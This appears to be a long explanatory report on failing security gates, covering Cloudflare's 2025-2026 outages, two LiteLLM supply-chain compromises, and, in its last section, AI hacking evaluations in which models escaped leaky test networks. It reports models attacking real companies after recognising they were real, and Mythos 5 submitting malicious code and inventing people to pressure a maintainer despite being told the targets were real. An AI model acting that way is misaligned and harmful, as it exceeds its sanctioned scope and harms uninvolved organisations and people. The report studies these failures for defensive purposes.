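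Cloudflare's Email Security product was affected much less severely on the same day. It lost one of its sources of sender reputation data but kept delivering mail, with somewhat less accurate spam detection. Prince reports no critical effect on customers.

### Why the diagnosis took so long

Cloudflare was updating its database cluster one part at a time. The query produced a bad file if it ran on an updated part and a good file otherwise, so every five minutes the whole network received one or the other. ThousandEyes describes a service that worked at 11:35, failed at 11:40 and worked again at 11:45. The gradual update gave no protection, because each file went everywhere at once. Google Cloud's outage in June had spread in much the same way.

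An internal fault rarely comes and goes like this, but an attack can. Cloudflare's status page, which runs entirely on other companies' infrastructure, coincidentally went down too, leading some engineers to suspect an attack on both Cloudflare and the page. They thought of Aisuru, the source of several recent attacks that had flooded websites with traffic. The first visible symptom also misled engineers. It appeared in Workers KV, the storage service that had failed in June, and they spent about an hour and a half trying to restore it.

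| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:20 | The network begins to fail |
| 11:48 | Cloudflare publishes its first notice |
| 13:05 | Workers KV and Access bypass the newer proxy |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the feature file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop the production of new files |
| 14:30 | A good file reaches the whole network, and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services have recovered |

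The bypass at 13:05 switched Workers KV and Access, Cloudflare's identity check, back to the older proxy. That version had the same fault but did less damage, so both services improved. Customers' websites weren't repaired until 14:30, when engineers manually put an earlier file into the distribution queue and restarted the proxies. A gate that fails stale goes back to an earlier file automatically.

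The bot check remained unreliable after the websites came back. At 16:04, an hour and a half after the main repair, Cloudflare (2025) warned in a live notice that scores would still be affected intermittently. Customers who blocked visitors with low scores could therefore still have been blocking real people.

### Locked out of the controls

A customer on the older proxy could in principle have reopened its website by switching off one rule. But this meant logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and the login page used Cloudflare's bot test, Turnstile, which depended on the failed proxy and didn't load. Only customers who were already logged in, or whose programs had a token for Cloudflare's API, could still change their settings.

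Logins to Cloudflare's dashboard recovered at about 13:10, then failed again from 14:40 to 15:30 because so many people tried to log in at once after the main repair. Access refused most new logins until the bypass at 13:05. People who had already logged in to their company's applications were unaffected, and Access let nobody in without a check.

Cloudflare's own staff had a similar problem. The company protects its internal tools with its own security products, and according to *Code Orange* these kept engineers from reaching tools they needed for the repair. A Kubernetes webhook that has to approve its own replacement creates the same kind of circular dependency.

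### Customers who went around the gate

Some customers restored their websites by bypassing Cloudflare. They changed their records in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a website's name into the address of a machine, so that visitors went directly to their own servers. ThousandEyes saw the first such changes at around 11:48, when Cloudflare acknowledged the problem, and more through the early afternoon.

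Krebs on Security (2025) reports that many others couldn't do this because they were unable to reach Cloudflare's portal or also relied on Cloudflare for DNS. The same outage therefore prevented them from changing the DNS record.

Customers who bypassed Cloudflare restored their websites but lost all of its protections. Only the bot module had broken, but they also lost the web application firewall, which blocks common attacks such as database commands hidden in a web form. Aaron Turner of the security advisory firm IANS Research told Krebs on Security that several prominent sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. He pointed out that attackers can see DNS changes, so a criminal group that Cloudflare had been keeping away from a shop would know that the shop was now exposed.

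Turner was also concerned that Cloudflare's filtering had hidden weaknesses in websites. Developers may never have fixed them because the firewall blocked every attempt to exploit them. One company Turner was advising saw a huge increase in logged traffic and was still separating attacks from noise the next day. The danger is plausible, but the article doesn't name any company that was breached this way, so it is unknown whether any harm resulted.

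The social network X had switched by about 13:40, according to ThousandEyes. Its website then stayed up, but network delay increased, especially far from its servers.

| Test location | Delay through Cloudflare | Delay without Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|
| Seattle | 4.1 ms | 8.3 ms |
| Dublin | 2.4 ms | 114 ms |
| Tokyo | 1.2 ms | 112 ms |

Cloudflare repaired the main fault 50 minutes later, but X didn't return to Cloudflare until the next day. Switching away gained X less than an hour of service but left it without Cloudflare's protection for many hours. X couldn't have known the repair was close, and it may have had other defenses. Some organizations stayed off Cloudflare for 24 hours or longer, perhaps to make sure the repair would last.

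This behavior weakens the case for making a supplier's gate fail closed. If customers respond to an outage by removing the gate, their traffic goes through without any of its checks, often for longer than the outage lasts. They would have been much safer if the proxy had let traffic past the bot module and kept the firewall running.

A company can reduce the risk by setting clear criteria beforehand for when to switch and regularly testing the alternative route, as Hicks (2025) recommends in *The Nov. 18 Cloudflare Outage*. The consultant Martin Greenfield advised Krebs on Security's readers to use more than one DNS provider and to spread their firewall protection. This costs more because someone has to keep two sets of rules consistent. After returning to Cloudflare, a company should make its servers refuse connections that don't come through it, because the temporary DNS record has published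 the servers' address.

### The outage of 5 December

Less than three weeks later, an urgent security measure led to a second outage. Researchers had disclosed a flaw in React Server Components, part of a popular framework for building websites. TechInformed (2025) reports that the flaw had the maximum severity rating of 10.0 and let attackers run their own code on a server without logging in.

Cloudflare's firewall can block such attacks, but it examined only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's contents. To protect more customers, engineers began raising the limit to 1 megabyte and released the change gradually. An internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Since no customer's traffic depended on the tool, they turned it off through a different system, which reaches every server within seconds.

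To turn the tool off, they used a kill switch, a control for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They had used it many times, but never on a rule that runs another set of rules. The older proxy correctly skipped the rule, but the code failed when it then tried to read the results the rule would have produced. The outage affected customers who still used the older proxy and had turned on Cloudflare's standard firewall rules. Their websites returned errors for about 25 minutes, from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC. Cloudflare (2025) reports that these customers accounted for 28% of the web traffic it serves.

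The newer proxy handled the change without an error. In November the newer version had crashed while the older one kept running, so engineers could move Workers KV and Access to the older one. Two independently written versions of a gate are less likely to share a fault than two copies of the same program, which gives some protection against common mode failure. But few companies would maintain two versions permanently, and Cloudflare has both only because it hasn't finished moving to the newer one.

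The second outage was much shorter because the alarms went off within three minutes and the cause was a change that engineers had just made. The blog post *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025) warns against concluding from two failures in a month that Cloudflare had become less reliable. If 12 plane crashes fall at random over a year, the chance of exactly one in each month is about 0.005%, so clusters are normal. This is a fair warning about timing, but in both outages a change reached the whole network before anyone could see its effect.

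### Releasing policy in steps

Cloudflare already released new software gradually. A new version went first to employees' traffic and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and the system reversed it automatically if errors rose. Configuration changes skipped these steps because the company wanted to be able to change its whole network in seconds. *Code Orange* acknowledges that this speed is rarely necessary.

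Cloudflare announced in *Code Orange* (2026) on 1 May that the repairs were complete. The main one is Snapstone, a system that packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the effect and reverses it if something goes wrong. It can handle a data file like the one in November or a single switch like the one in December. Cloudflare expects that if a file like November's were released now, the system would catch it after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic.

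In a hypothetical case where a bad file goes first to 1% of the network and monitoring catches it after ten minutes, visitors would lose as much service as in a six-second outage of the whole network. In November, visitors waited more than three hours for service to return.

Free customers bear more of the remaining risk because they receive many changes first. Gradual release is also harder for the bot module's file, which has a new version every five minutes, or 2,016 a week. Cloudflare's example of the new method is its Workers runtime, which runs customers' programs and had just over 50 releases in a week, some of them overlapping. The company must either check the bot files very quickly or send them out less often, which would give new bots more time before the model can recognize them.

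The unfinished repairs caused another outage in February 2026. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, and engineers were automating the removal of addresses that customers no longer wanted there. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, explain that the new program requested the blocks of addresses awaiting deletion but left the filter's value empty, so the server ignored the filter and returned every block. The program then started deleting them all.

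The program withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. At that rate, it would have withdrawn all of them in a little over three hours. Because it worked through the list step by step rather than removing everything at once, the engineer could stop it before it affected most customers. Cloudflare now plans a circuit breaker to stop changes that are too fast or too broad.

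The tools that would have made recovery quicker were not yet in use. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, considers this unavoidable, since a known risk remains until the work to remove it is finished. In late October 2026, Cloudflare's list of outage reports included no later network-wide failure of its own, which is encouraging but covers only eight months.

### What failing stale costs

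Cloudflare's gates now try to fail stale before they fail open or closed. In simplified form, a gate of this kind loads a new configuration as follows:

```
load(new_config):
    if new_config is readable and within limits:
        use new_config
        after it has run without errors, store it as last_good
    else if last_good exists:
        use last_good and raise an alarm
    else:
        apply the failure setting for this check   # open or closed
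```

This would have worked very well for the bot module in November. The module's previous file was minutes old, and a bot the model could recognize at 11:15 was probably still recognizable at 14:30.

Keeping the old configuration is much less useful when the new one contains an urgent block. Suppose a company adds a firewall rule against the React attack, but an unrelated rule in the same file has an error. The gate rejects the file and keeps the previous day's rules. All the websites work, but attackers can still exploit the React flaw, which has the highest possible severity rating. Nobody complains about a missing block, so somebody has to respond to the alarm.

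Keeping urgent blocks in a small, separate file would help, because an error in an ordinary rule could then no longer hold them back. The gate can also limit how old its configuration may be. A day might be acceptable for bot features, but a few minutes could be too long for a list of stolen credentials. With an outdated list, as with stored verdicts, the gate would keep accepting credentials that the company had canceled, so for that list failing stale is nearly the same as failing open. The age limit also matters if someone deliberately stops updates from reaching the gate.

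Failing stale also does not help when the gate can read a harmful configuration. The December change was valid, and the proxy failed only when it acted on the new configuration. Gradual release could have caught that error, because it includes monitoring traffic after a change.

Old data can also limit the effect of another organisation's mistake. On 5 May 2026 the registry for Germany's .de addresses published faulty digital signatures, which made millions of websites unreachable. Cloudflare's address lookup service reduced the effect by continuing to give out stored answers.

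### What failing open costs

If the bot module has no usable old file, it now fails open so that visitors can still reach customers' websites. The better choice depends on what a customer uses the bot check for. A newspaper that blocks programs from copying its articles loses little if they get in for three hours, but it would lose all its readers during that time if the check failed closed.

An online shop may use the same check to stop programs from trying stolen passwords. Suppose bots make 1,000 attempts a minute and one in 1,000 succeeds. If the check failed open for 190 minutes, the length of November's outage, they would get into 190 customers' accounts. The shop might prefer to close its login page and leave the rest of its site open. If it has its own limit on login attempts, or asks customers for a second proof of identity, it can accept the risk of letting the bot check fail open.

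Cloudflare can't know which of these customers it is protecting. In its December report, it said some services would probably let customers choose between failing open and closed, but its account of the finished work doesn't mention that option. A customer that depends on bot scores should therefore find out what its rules do when there is no score.

### Emergency routes for staff

In November, Cloudflare had break-glass access, but only a handful of staff could use it and it covered few of the company's tools. Cloudflare has since reviewed which tools engineers need to find and repair a fault, and has built backup ways to authorize access to 18 key services.

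Each of these is also a way around a gate, and wider access gives an intruder more accounts to steal. The usual precautions are to record every use, review it afterwards and make the access expire. An emergency route must also work without the system it replaces, unlike WARP's override in June.

People are also likely to make mistakes with a procedure they have only read about. After trying the routes in small teams, Cloudflare held a drill across its engineering department on 7 April 2026, with more than 200 staff.

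## LiteLLM: when the gateway itself is compromised

The outages at Google Cloud and Cloudflare began with mistakes by the companies' own engineers, but an attacker can also take control of a gate. In March and October 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, an open-source AI gateway that holds model providers' keys, routes requests to the providers and applies rules.

### What a gateway does for a team

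Suppose a company has 40 applications that use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Without a gateway, each application needs its own keys and code for each provider's format. With LiteLLM, every application uses one format, and the gateway translates it for more than 100 models, according to LiteLLM's overview. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports 97 million LiteLLM downloads a month.

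The applications also no longer need the providers' keys. Each has its own gateway key, which an administrator can limit to certain models or a monthly budget. If an application leaks its key, the administrator can cancel it without interrupting the other 39 applications. The gateway's logs show which team sent each request and what it cost.

### Which provider failures switching catches

Many teams install a gateway for reliability, because it can retry a failed request or send it to another provider. Brightwave, whose agents process billions of tokens a day, can reach the same Claude model through Anthropic, Amazon or Google. According to TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, providers' status pages have reported outages that Brightwave's customers didn't notice.

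TechTrenches distinguishes three kinds of provider failure: the provider returns an error, its answers get worse, or it withdraws access. Switching on errors deals only with the first, and even then the details matter:

- On 25 October 2026, five Claude models had raised error rates for half an hour. A backup list that went from one Claude model to another on the same service would have met one error after another.
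- On 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages, so a backup from a different company might have been down too.
- On 2 June, a broken rate limiter at OpenAI told users of its coding tool for about 50 minutes that they had sent too many requests. A gateway that responds to this error by waiting would have kept waiting.

If a provider returns a poor answer in the correct format, the gateway records a success. Asking the same test questions every day and comparing the answers would catch some of these cases. When a provider permanently withdraws a model, the team needs a replacement that does the work equally well, and finding one requires testing in advance.

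A provider can also steal its customers' prompts without returning any errors. The security company Dragos planted unique links and passwords in about two million prompts and sent them to AI hosting companies between July and November. Somebody used the planted links and passwords, which proved that the prompts had been read. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to such hosts, then removed three hosts. Automatic switching can increase this risk, because it may send a prompt to a host that the customer never chose.

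Switching accounts can also cause errors. In February, according to LiteLLM's incident reports, follow-up requests to OpenAI models failed when LiteLLM sent them through a different organization's key, because part of the conversation was encrypted for the organization that had started it. The gateway has to keep such a conversation on the same account, even if another is less busy.

### When the gateway goes down

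A gateway adds its own downtime to that of the providers, like any gate in series with a service. Portkey, another AI gateway, had an outage in November 2026. During such an outage, an application that reaches its providers only through the gateway can't get around the problem by switching providers.

In April, some customers' LiteLLM gateways froze for 30 to 120 seconds when their database stopped responding. Kubernetes treated the frozen gateways as dead and terminated them. The code that froze was meant to keep the gateway running through a short database outage.

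In September, a provider kept failing and one customer's gateway kept retrying. Redis, a separate program where the gateway keeps temporary data, was unreachable at the same time. Retries are supposed to protect users from a provider's failure, but these helped spread it because a bug roughly doubled the size of the record of failed attempts each time. One process grew to 61 gigabytes, and users got thousands of errors. LiteLLM fixed the bug in version 1.100.1.

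A company can keep a direct route to one provider, with a separate key, for its most important application. Requests that take this break-glass route skip the gateway's rules and spending limits. LiteLLM *v1.83.3-stable* also introduced a setting that lets operators fail open on content checks alone, so that a request continues when such a check breaks.

### The compromise of March 2026

The March attack reached LiteLLM through a security tool. LiteLLM's build process, which tests the code and publishes new versions, used a scanner called Trivy to look for known flaws. Attackers had stolen credentials from Trivy's maker, Aqua Security, in late February. Aqua replaced its credentials, but attackers still had some valid ones and used them on 19 March to put malicious code into Trivy, according to Trend Micro.

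Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons in *Security Townhall Updates* why this put LiteLLM at risk.

1. The build process didn't pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it could pick up a malicious one.
2. All the build steps shared one environment, so the scanner could read secrets meant for other steps.
3. Those secrets included permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM.

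LiteLLM believes the scanner stole these credentials. The attackers then bypassed the build process and uploaded two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public index from which Python developers install software. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes from 10:39 UTC on 24 March, until PyPI quarantined them.

The malicious code searched a computer's settings for passwords and keys, including remote login keys, credentials for the three largest cloud services, Kubernetes tokens and database passwords. Wiz's *Three’s a Crowd* also lists secrets from build systems and cryptocurrency wallets. People noticed the attack quickly because a bug made the malware keep starting copies of itself until the machine crashed. Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys* argues that better-written code might have gone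 on stealing unnoticed.

LiteLLM's official Docker image, which packages the gateway with everything it needs, was unaffected. It used fixed versions of its components and didn't install LiteLLM from PyPI. Some of the people at risk had never chosen LiteLLM, because other AI tools install it as a component.

Estimates of the exposure vary. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed it between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC without pinning a version to check their systems, since the packages weren't fully deleted until 16:00. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes the 40 minutes as the end of a five-day collection run. By its analysis, more than 2,500 organizations may have been exposed, 95% of them before the LiteLLM packages appeared.

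If that is correct, the two LiteLLM releases can account for only about 125 of the 2,500 organizations. The rest were probably exposed through earlier parts of the same campaign, which began with Trivy five days before. Headlines such as *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) would then greatly overstate LiteLLM's share.

An exposed organization is also not necessarily a victim. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock linked a stolen 153-gigabyte archive to 2,488 corporate domains. A company's domain can appear in such an archive because a supplier's computer held a password for it, or because the archive contains a password that no longer works.

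### The compromise of October 2026

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, but malware was published through the new process seven months later. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, the project had signed its Docker images, replaced its permanent publishing credentials, and restricted publishing to an account tied to one laptop in its office.

Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, trace the attack to a mistake in May:

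1. On 27 May somebody at LiteLLM published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal system for running agents. Colleagues soon removed the file and marked its keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key.
2. The agent system needed to propose code changes on GitHub. Instead of a token limited to that job, it held one belonging to an owner of LiteLLM's whole GitHub organization. On 10 October an attacker used the master key to get this token.
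3. With the owner's access, the attacker collected more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to change the release system but couldn't get the required approval, so they used the owner's token to switch that requirement off.
5. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step normally required the account on the office laptop. Earlier that week, LiteLLM had relaxed this rule to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could release a version. But the two-person rule was enforced by checking for two credentials, and one person had stolen both. An approval tied to a physical device is much harder to steal remotely.

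Jensen and Wang point out that anyone with an owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway. Relaxing the rule probably only made the attack harder to notice. The more serious weakness was that the same token gave both access to the release system and control over its safeguards. An owner who can change a gate's rules should need someone else's approval to do it, preferably through a system that the owner's token doesn't control.

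The signature didn't protect users either, because LiteLLM's official release process had built and signed the malicious version. A signature can show that a release came from that process, but not that the process used the right code. For the same reason, the public Docker images were infected this time.

The compromised version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC. The Docker images stayed up until 14:20, because LiteLLM first had to wake the people who could remove them. The incident did not affect customers of LiteLLM's private registry.

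Ankura (2026) noted on 23 October that nobody had established a link between this attack and the one in March. But incomplete revocation helped both attacks. Aqua replaced its stolen credentials but left some usable, and LiteLLM recognized that its master key was exposed but left it working for almost five months. After a key is revoked, somebody should try to use it to confirm that it no longer works.

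### What the October malware sought from gateways

Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) found that the malware stole cloud credentials, developers' secrets and keys for AI providers. It ran whenever Python started on the machine, even if no program loaded LiteLLM. On a gateway with a database, it also targeted the stored provider keys. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites Wiz's finding that the malware queried the table where LiteLLM keeps them.

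LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the gateway must decrypt them to use them. According to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*, the decryption key is on the same machine as the gateway, and provider keys in configuration files aren't encrypted. Encryption therefore protects the keys in the database if someone steals a copy of it, but does little against malware running on the gateway.

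The malware's code shows what it tried to take, but not how many gateways lost their keys. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the bad version, but many downloads come from automated systems, and one company can account for hundreds.

At least some of the theft succeeded. About four and a half hours after the upload, and less than three hours after PyPI removed the package, the attacker was trying stolen AWS credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A company that waited until the next morning to replace its keys could already have been paying for someone else's use of AI.

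A gateway's logs can also contain keys. In March LiteLLM disclosed a separate bug that could copy users' keys, unencrypted, into spending logs and monitoring systems when a certain kind of content check was in use. Anyone with access to those logs could have read the keys. LiteLLM also at first suspected that the attacker had found the GitHub tokens in an internal gateway's logs, but the root-cause report replaced that explanation. The remedy is to remove credentials before writing a log entry and to restrict who can read the logs.

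### Flaws in the gateway's own code

An attacker can exploit a serious flaw in an ordinary release instead of relying on a malicious one. The table summarizes six flaws that LiteLLM's notices and ITPro describe. Upgrading fixes each of them.

| Kind of flaw | Who could have used it | Fixed in version |
|---|---|---|
| Missing permission check on administrative functions | Any user with a valid key to the gateway | 1.83.0 (LiteLLM) or 1.83.9 (Check Point) |
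| Bypass of the login check | Outsiders, if the operator had turned on an optional login method | 1.83.0 |
| Unsafe commands when setting up a tool server | A user with a valid key | 1.83.7 |
| Database injection in the code that checks keys | Probably anyone who could send the gateway a request | 1.83.7 |
| Requests redirected to an outside server | Any user of the gateway | 1.83.9 |
| Bypass of the login for management functions | Outsiders, in set-ups that met three conditions | 1.84.0 |

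LiteLLM and the security company Check Point disagree about the first row, so operators should go by the later version. The redirection flaw could send a provider's key to an attacker, and its severity score is 5.3 out of 10, according to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*. That score seems low for a program whose main purpose is to hold such keys.

Several of these flaws let an ordinary user become an administrator or access other people's keys. In a company where every developer has a gateway key, one stolen laptop could give an attacker the same access. Check Point advises operators to test whether users with limited roles can exceed them. It also warns that other products contain LiteLLM, so a company may be running a vulnerable gateway that it did not deliberately install.

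### One breach, every account

Keeping provider keys in a gateway can make leaks rarer but larger. Suppose each of the 40 applications has its own key and a 1% chance per year of leaking it, independently of the others. The company then has a 33% chance of at least one leak each year, and an average of 0.4 applications a year are affected. If all the keys are instead in a gateway with a 1% chance per year of a breach, the average is still 0.4 applications a year, but any breach exposes all 40 applications' keys at once.

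A single gateway may be easier to protect than 40 applications, some of which nobody maintains. But it is also a more attractive target, so it may need much better protection just to keep the risk at 1%.

Losing all the keys at once is also worse than 40 separate losses. The company has to cancel its keys at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at the same time, and every application stops until new keys are in place. The backup providers don't help, because their keys were in the same gateway.

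A gateway concentrates more access when it also manages agents' tools. LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates* describes how the gateway stores users' access tokens for services such as GitHub and Slack and adds them to requests itself. This is good protection against prompt injection, since an agent can't reveal a token it never receives. But an attacker who controls the gateway may be able to read a company's messages and change its code, as well as run up its AI bills.

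### What the remedies would have changed

Pinning an uncompromised version would have protected users against both malicious releases. The October figures suggest how much this matters. Socket's figure of about 23 million downloads a week implies about 237,000 in the 104 minutes that the bad version was on PyPI. Only about 49,000 downloads were of that version, so roughly four in five were probably of older ones. This is a rough estimate, because downloads vary by the hour.

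Pinning a version also keeps its flaws, so waiting before each upgrade is a reasonable compromise. A one-day wait would have avoided both attacks. Waiting doesn't depend on other users getting infected first, because security companies examine new releases. Socket published its October analysis about two hours after the upload.

Urgent fixes can't always wait a day. LiteLLM warns that attackers can use AI agents to turn a published fix into an attack before users have upgraded. In November it opened a private registry that distributes the most serious fixes before they become public, so users without access get them later.

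Short-lived credentials would probably have prevented the March releases, since the scanner would have found no permanent publishing credentials to steal. They didn't prevent the October release, because the attacker used the official release process, which obtained short-lived credentials itself. A provider key that expired after an hour would have been useless to a thief who first tried it four hours later, but malware that remains on the gateway can simply take the replacement key.

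Gateways can also put limits on the keys they give to applications. Fastly's *Managing virtual keys in AI Runtime Control* describes keys with an expiry date and a monthly budget, which the gateway can block once they expire or exceed the budget. These limits help when an application leaks its key. They don't apply to a thief who takes the key issued by the provider and bypasses the gateway, so the company also needs a spending limit in its account with each provider.

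Keeping the keys outside the gateway limits what a thief can take from its database. Cloudflare's AI Gateway can store provider keys or accept them with each request, according to Cloudflare's *Troubleshooting*. If applications send their own keys, a stolen database contains none of them. But a compromised gateway could still read each key as it passed through, and the company would again have to protect keys in 40 applications. A middle course is to keep the keys in a separate store, where the gateway fetches one only when it needs it. Administrators can cut off the gateway's access to the store and check which keys it fetched.

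Giving each team its own gateway limits the damage from a stolen administrator key or an exploited flaw in one gateway. With eight gateways of five applications each, such a breach would expose an eighth of the applications. This works only if the gateways have separate databases and provider keys. It doesn't help if all eight install the same malicious release at the same time, which is another common mode failure. The company could upgrade one gateway first and the others a few days later, but it would have eight gateways to maintain.

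Restricting where the gateway can connect is probably the best protection against malware that is already inside. A gateway only needs to reach its model providers, tool servers, database and a few other internal systems, so a network rule can block every other destination by default. In both attacks, the malware sent stolen data to internet addresses that didn't belong to LiteLLM, although some resembled the company's own. A rule that allowed only an exact list of destinations would have blocked those transfers. It would also stop a flaw from redirecting requests to an unknown server.

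This rule has to run outside the gateway, or malware could change it. It can't stop an intruder from using the keys through the gateway, because those requests go to permitted providers. Much of the October malware ran on developers' laptops and build machines, which are harder to restrict because they need to reach far more of the internet. Those machines shouldn't hold the gateway's provider keys.

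## AI security tests that reached real systems in 2026

A block on outbound connections would have contained the LiteLLM malware, but such blocks are not always in force. AI developers test how well their models can attack computers, usually on a simulated network with no internet access. In 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google entered real organizations' systems during such tests because a connection that should have been closed was open.

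The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model gets a fictional scenario and has to find secret information on a target machine. To measure everything the model can do, developers turn off the filters that normally stop it from helping with attacks. The network boundary then has to protect systems outside the test.

### Four incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a longer assessment in September. All four took place in test environments supplied by Irregular, which tests models' hacking abilities for AI developers.

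| Model | What it did outside the test | What it did when the systems looked real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a company that shared the fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of its live data | Recognized that the company was real, and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems | Decided that the internet was simulated, and continued |
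| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Eventually decided that the target was real, and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet studied this case in depth |

In each incident, the test machines were supposed to have no internet access, and Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had none, but machines inside Irregular's environment could reach the internet. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular explains that some realistic tests need controlled internet access, and promises to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. A customer can't know whether a test has internet access without checking.

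Anthropic found the first three incidents on 24 July, a day after it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in response to a separate incident at OpenAI. The earliest of the three had happened in April. The fourth happened in January but went unnoticed until August, because the first review missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across those transcripts while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

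The victims had not agreed to any test. Anthropic could at first reach only two of the first three organizations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Only the security systems of PyPI, the public Python package index, reacted at the time, removing the malicious package after about an hour.

Reading transcripts is a poor way to find an open connection. The first three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs, so a reviewer who read a random 1% would have had about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. Irregular also says that the models usually went wrong only after hundreds of steps, and that monitoring tools flag much of the legitimate activity in a hacking test as suspicious. Trying to connect to the internet from the test machines would have revealed the fault before the first run.

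### The same supplier at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had been affected too. According to OpenAI (2026), the fictional target again shared its name with a real website, and a misconfiguration had given the models internet access after they had been told they had none.

Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a flaw in an outside service during a test by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI model 'hacked' another company's systems during testing* quotes Irregular as calling this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a test in May. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that internet access was again on by mistake. It also reports that Irregular told Google about the breaches in late July, and that Google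 said nothing publicly until journalists asked in September.

All four developers had the same kind of fault because they relied on one supplier's network settings. It was a common mode failure, even though the four are competitors with separate safety teams. Irregular traces the disclosures to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says its first three incidents each happened in a different scenario, so the open connection probably affected several scenarios.

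Irregular normally checks that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but it missed this little-known website. It now plans to repeat the check before each run, since someone can register a matching name at any time. The repeat check is worth doing, but a shared name would have been harmless on a closed network.

Google doesn't consider its case an alignment failure, because Gemini stopped all three times once it recognized that the companies were real, according to Bangla Mirror's *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026). However, Gemini had already broken in by then, and a single good outcome may be luck. Anthropic's research model also stopped, but it usually continued the attack when Anthropic reran the test from points in the transcript.

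The OpenAI incident that prompted Anthropic's review had a different cause. The test environment was sealed except for a service that supplied software packages, and the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, according to Financial Express' *How Meta's AI breached a real-world corporate network*. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Checking that forbidden connections fail would not have revealed the flaw, because it was in a service the models were allowed to use.

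### A British test with the internet on

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately left internet access on so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also turned off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Nine of the ten were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

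In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was avoided only because people were vigilant.

The actions began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. No alarm came earlier because no network rule forbade the connections and nobody was monitoring the agents' actions live. The institute had judged the risk acceptable for older models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved.

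Only the prompt set the agents' limits. According to OpenAI, it named the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within those limits.

### Why instructions are a weak boundary

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at the institute of whether clearer information would have stopped Mythos 5. The researchers summarized the model's work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, much as Claude Code shortens a long conversation. They added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. They then let the model continue, while another program simulated the replies to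 its actions so that nothing left the laboratory.

The statements did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. It had understood them at least in some sense, because when the researchers asked it directly, about four statements were enough for it to answer more than half the time that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

An explicit prohibition worked much better. When the researchers added a section to the summary telling the model not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. At 12%, a tester who put the model in this situation 20 times would have a 92% chance of seeing at least one attack. The prohibition might have worked better in the original prompt, where such limits usually appear.

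Other results show that instructions help but are not reliable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack. In reruns of the package incident, Mythos 5 stopped only after Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence that the internet was real.

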